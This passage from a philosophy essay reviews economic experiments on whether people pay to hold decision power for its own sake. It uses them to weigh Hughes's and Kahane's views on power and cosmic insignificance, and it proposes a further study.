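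Separate evidence supports the second motive, a wish for autonomy. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a finding by Neri and Rommeswinkel that people prefer others not to affect their earnings. It also cites research in which people refused to use an algorithm that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly influence its prediction. Ines might likewise accept the landlord's automatic heating only if he added a dial that moved the temperature by half a degree.

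These findings give Hughes little support, because someone can want a say in her own heating, or not want her earnings to depend on how well a stranger remembers capital cities, without wanting to move anything in another galaxy.

### Paying to decide for a stranger

Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *Preferences for Power*, designed a game in which no one else can affect the player's earnings. In the first part, a player can accept $12.30 each for herself and a stranger. Or she can pay a price, which varies by round up to $2, to choose how much the stranger gets, from nothing to $16.30.

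Suppose a player pays $1 to choose how much a stranger gets, and she chooses $9. She might have wanted the stranger to have $9, or she might have wanted to make the choice herself. The second part of the game separates these motives by offering her two fixed results: $11.30 for herself and $9 for the stranger, or $12.30 each. If she cares about the result, she should again pick the option that gives the stranger $9. If she takes $12.30 each, she seems to have paid earlier for being able to choose, since giving up $1 no longer lets her set the amount.

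The sessions involved 288 students at Pennsylvania State University. In a 2019 draft of the paper, about 28% of players valued power and showed no sign of caring about the stranger's earnings. They would give up more than a tenth of their potential payoff to choose. Including the players who cared about both, about 36% valued power. About 47% would not pay for either.

The players' choices support this reading. Of those who cared about the stranger's earnings, 94% always gave the largest amount allowed. The players who valued only power chose amounts across almost the whole range, and in the second part they abandoned their generous choices as readily as their stingy ones. Bertrand Russell thought that a politician who wants power as an end will adopt whatever programme is likely to get it, and these players seem to have been similarly unconcerned about what they chose.

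Pikulina and Tergiman then limited the amount players could give the stranger to $12.30, so paying for power no longer allowed them to be generous. About as many players as before valued power, but they would pay less for it.

In another version, when a player paid, a computer picked the stranger's earnings at random instead of letting the player choose them. Paying still gave the player causal influence over what the stranger got, but no control over the amount. Almost nobody valued this. Pikulina and Tergiman mention two earlier studies in which people were also unwilling to pay for a merely probabilistic effect on others. So people who value power seem to want control, and an agent that could nudge stars but not predict where they would go would lack the control these players valued.

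The version most relevant to Kahane's claim replaced the stranger with a charity. Players had the same amounts to choose from, but hardly any of them valued power for its own sake, and willingness to pay for it fell sharply. If they had only liked having more options, the change should not have mattered. They seem to have wanted power over a person, which is what Kahane says about the power-hungry. Another possible explanation is that people care more about what a charity gets than about what a fellow student gets. A player who cares about the result will tend to make the same choice in both parts of the game, so she would look charitable whether or not she also enjoyed deciding.

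### Paying when the outcome doesn't matter to the chooser

In *Who wants Power*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) recruited 1,800 people online, 300 each from the United States, Mexico, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland and Portugal. They first found two results that each participant liked equally well, instead of working out afterwards whether a player cared about the result.

Each participant first made ten choices about payments to two strangers. One option always gave each stranger 2,000 points. The other gave the first stranger 3,000 points and the second an amount that changed from round to round. A participant who preferred the equal split when the second stranger would otherwise get 1,300 points, but the unequal split when he would get 1,500, was probably indifferent at about 1,400.

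The participant then faced the same pair of options again, with two new strangers. She could choose between the options herself or let another participant choose, and the price of choosing herself varied from round to round. Sometimes the price was negative, so she would earn more by choosing. Since she liked both options equally, all she could gain by choosing, apart from any payment, was making the decision herself. She also chose in private, so she could not gain status by choosing.

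Gomez-Martinez and Herz could find a point of indifference for 1,514 people, who divided as follows:

| Response | Share of participants | Average amount, out of 2,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to decide | 41.4% | 163.5 |
| Would pay nothing either way | 39.8% | 0 |
| Would pay to avoid deciding | 18.8% | 93.9 |

On average, participants would pay about 50 points to decide, or 2.5% of what they had. Error in measuring the point at which they were indifferent between the options is unlikely to explain this. The 1,005 participants who were perfectly consistent in the first step, which located their indifference to within about ten points, would still pay 44 points on average. Few people would probably give up that much of their own money to correct a ten-point error in a stranger's.

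These sums are tiny, averaging about 14 pence at the experiment's exchange rate among those who wanted to decide. Gomez-Martinez and Herz think they probably underestimated the wish for power because they measured only one narrow kind. They may also have overestimated it, since making a choice is more interesting than leaving it to someone else, and people might pay 14 pence just to have something more interesting to do. Pikulina and Tergiman guarded against boredom by making every player type something whether or not she had paid.

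The people who would pay more to decide cared less about equality between the two strangers. They also viewed army rule and strong leaders who ignore parliament somewhat more favorably, and democracy somewhat less favorably. These associations fit Hughes's example of totalitarian rulers, but they are weak. Their size relative to the margin of error suggests that each accounts for less than 1% of the differences in political attitudes across the full sample, which is too little to predict who would become a dictator.

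Gomez-Martinez and Herz also gave participants a standard questionnaire about the wish for power. People who would pay to decide scored higher on it, but the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for personality, income and similar traits. Gomez-Martinez and Herz suggest that the questionnaire measures the wish for prestige and other benefits along with the wish for power. If so, asking people whether they want power will not settle whether Hughes or Kahane is right about why they want it.

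*Allure of Power* (2025) builds on Pikulina and Tergiman's game to separate three things that might attract people to power: affecting how much others get, having discretion, and gaining recognition. Recognition is close to the status that Kahane mentions. The study also measures how often people buy power and then don't use it, which is roughly Ines's position in August.

### Between Hughes and Kahane

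Hughes and Kahane are each partly right about power in general. Many people will pay for power that gets them nothing else, as Hughes would expect. But most people in both experiments won't, as Kahane would expect, and nearly a fifth of Gomez-Martinez and Herz's participants would pay to be rid of it. The participants decided in private, so a wish for status can't fully explain why some of them wanted power.

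Two-fifths of the participants paid to choose between two options when they had no reason to prefer either, which casts some doubt on Kahane's remark that the operator of the orbit turner would soon find it pointless to choose between orbits. But the choice made a large difference to the strangers, one of whom would get 1,000 points more under one option than under the other. Nobody has anything at stake in the orbit of a lifeless planet, and the experiment with charities suggests that people's interest in power may depend on whom it affects.

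None of these experiments measured how significant anyone felt. No published study seems to have tested what people crave when they feel cosmically insignificant, which is what Hughes and Kahane disagree about. Such a study would have to vary our power and the existence of other life separately. Researchers could show people a film that zooms out from the Earth to the most distant galaxies, ask each of them to imagine one of four situations, and have them rate how insignificant humanity would seem to them in it. The two diagnoses predict different patterns:

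| Situation | If Hughes is right | If Kahane is right |
|---|---|---|
| We are alone and can affect only the Earth | Very insignificant | Less insignificant |
| We are alone and can move lifeless planets | Less insignificant | Less insignificant |
| There are many civilisations and we can affect only the Earth | Very insignificant | Very insignificant |
| There are many civilisations and we can move lifeless planets | Less insignificant | Very insignificant |

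The researchers would need to tell participants outright that nothing else in an empty universe has value, because Kahane thinks people overlook this. They should also ask separately about loneliness, because people might mistake it for insignificance. Hughes might be making this mistake when he reports that imagining a barren universe makes him feel worse, if anything.

People are not always good at predicting how they would feel with a power they have never had, so a second test should involve real choices. Half the participants would watch the film about galaxies and half a film about something else, such as baking. Some in each half could then pay to choose which of two equally dull rocks a robot moves in a remote desert, knowing that nobody would ever find out who chose. The others could pay to choose which of two payments strangers receive, where the participants like both options equally.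 If the film about galaxies made people pay more to choose the rock, that would support Hughes. If it made them pay more only to choose for strangers, they would seem to want power over people, as Kahane says the power-hungry do. If it changed neither, the feeling of insignificance probably isn't a craving for power. Moving a rock is a poor substitute for moving a planet, but researchers could afford to test it.

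### Why wanting control does not make it worth having

Even if the study entirely supported Hughes, he would still deny that anyone has reason to want power for its own sake. This would be consistent, because a motive need not be a normative reason.

Economists also use "intrinsic" more loosely than philosophers. When Gomez-Martinez and Herz call a preference for power intrinsic, they mean that people will pay for power even when it brings no better outcome and no status. Such a person may still want power as a means to the enjoyment of deciding, which she values for its own sake. One could test this by asking whether she would be just as content to believe falsely that her choice had counted. If she would, she didn't want control for its own sake, even in the experiment.

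Some people would surely say no, and mean it. But their wish can be explained without assuming that power has final value. Outside the laboratory, making the decisions usually brings money, safety or respect, so people may come to like deciding and still like it when an experimenter has removed those benefits. Similarly, a man who grew up hungry may like to keep forty tins of soup although he now lives above a supermarket. His past explains this equally well whether or not the last two tins are any use to him.

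Agreement among people might be some evidence that a thing is good, but people do not agree that power is good. If the two-fifths who would pay to decide are evidence that deciding has final value, the fifth who would pay to avoid it are evidence that it has final disvalue. Their reluctance also counts against the view that all agents crave power as such. It does not refute the Nietzschean claim that every action aims at overcoming resistance, since choosing between two options on a screen involves hardly any resistance.

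On a desire-based view of reasons, a participant who would pay 14 pence to choose has a reason to choose, and one who would pay 8 pence to avoid choosing has a reason to let someone else do it. Because these reasons depend on desires, an agent without the desire to choose gains no such reason from being able to steer stars. The people affected by the choice have desires too. If Neri and Rommeswinkel are right that people prefer others not to affect their earnings, the strangers in these games might have paid something to keep anyone from deciding.
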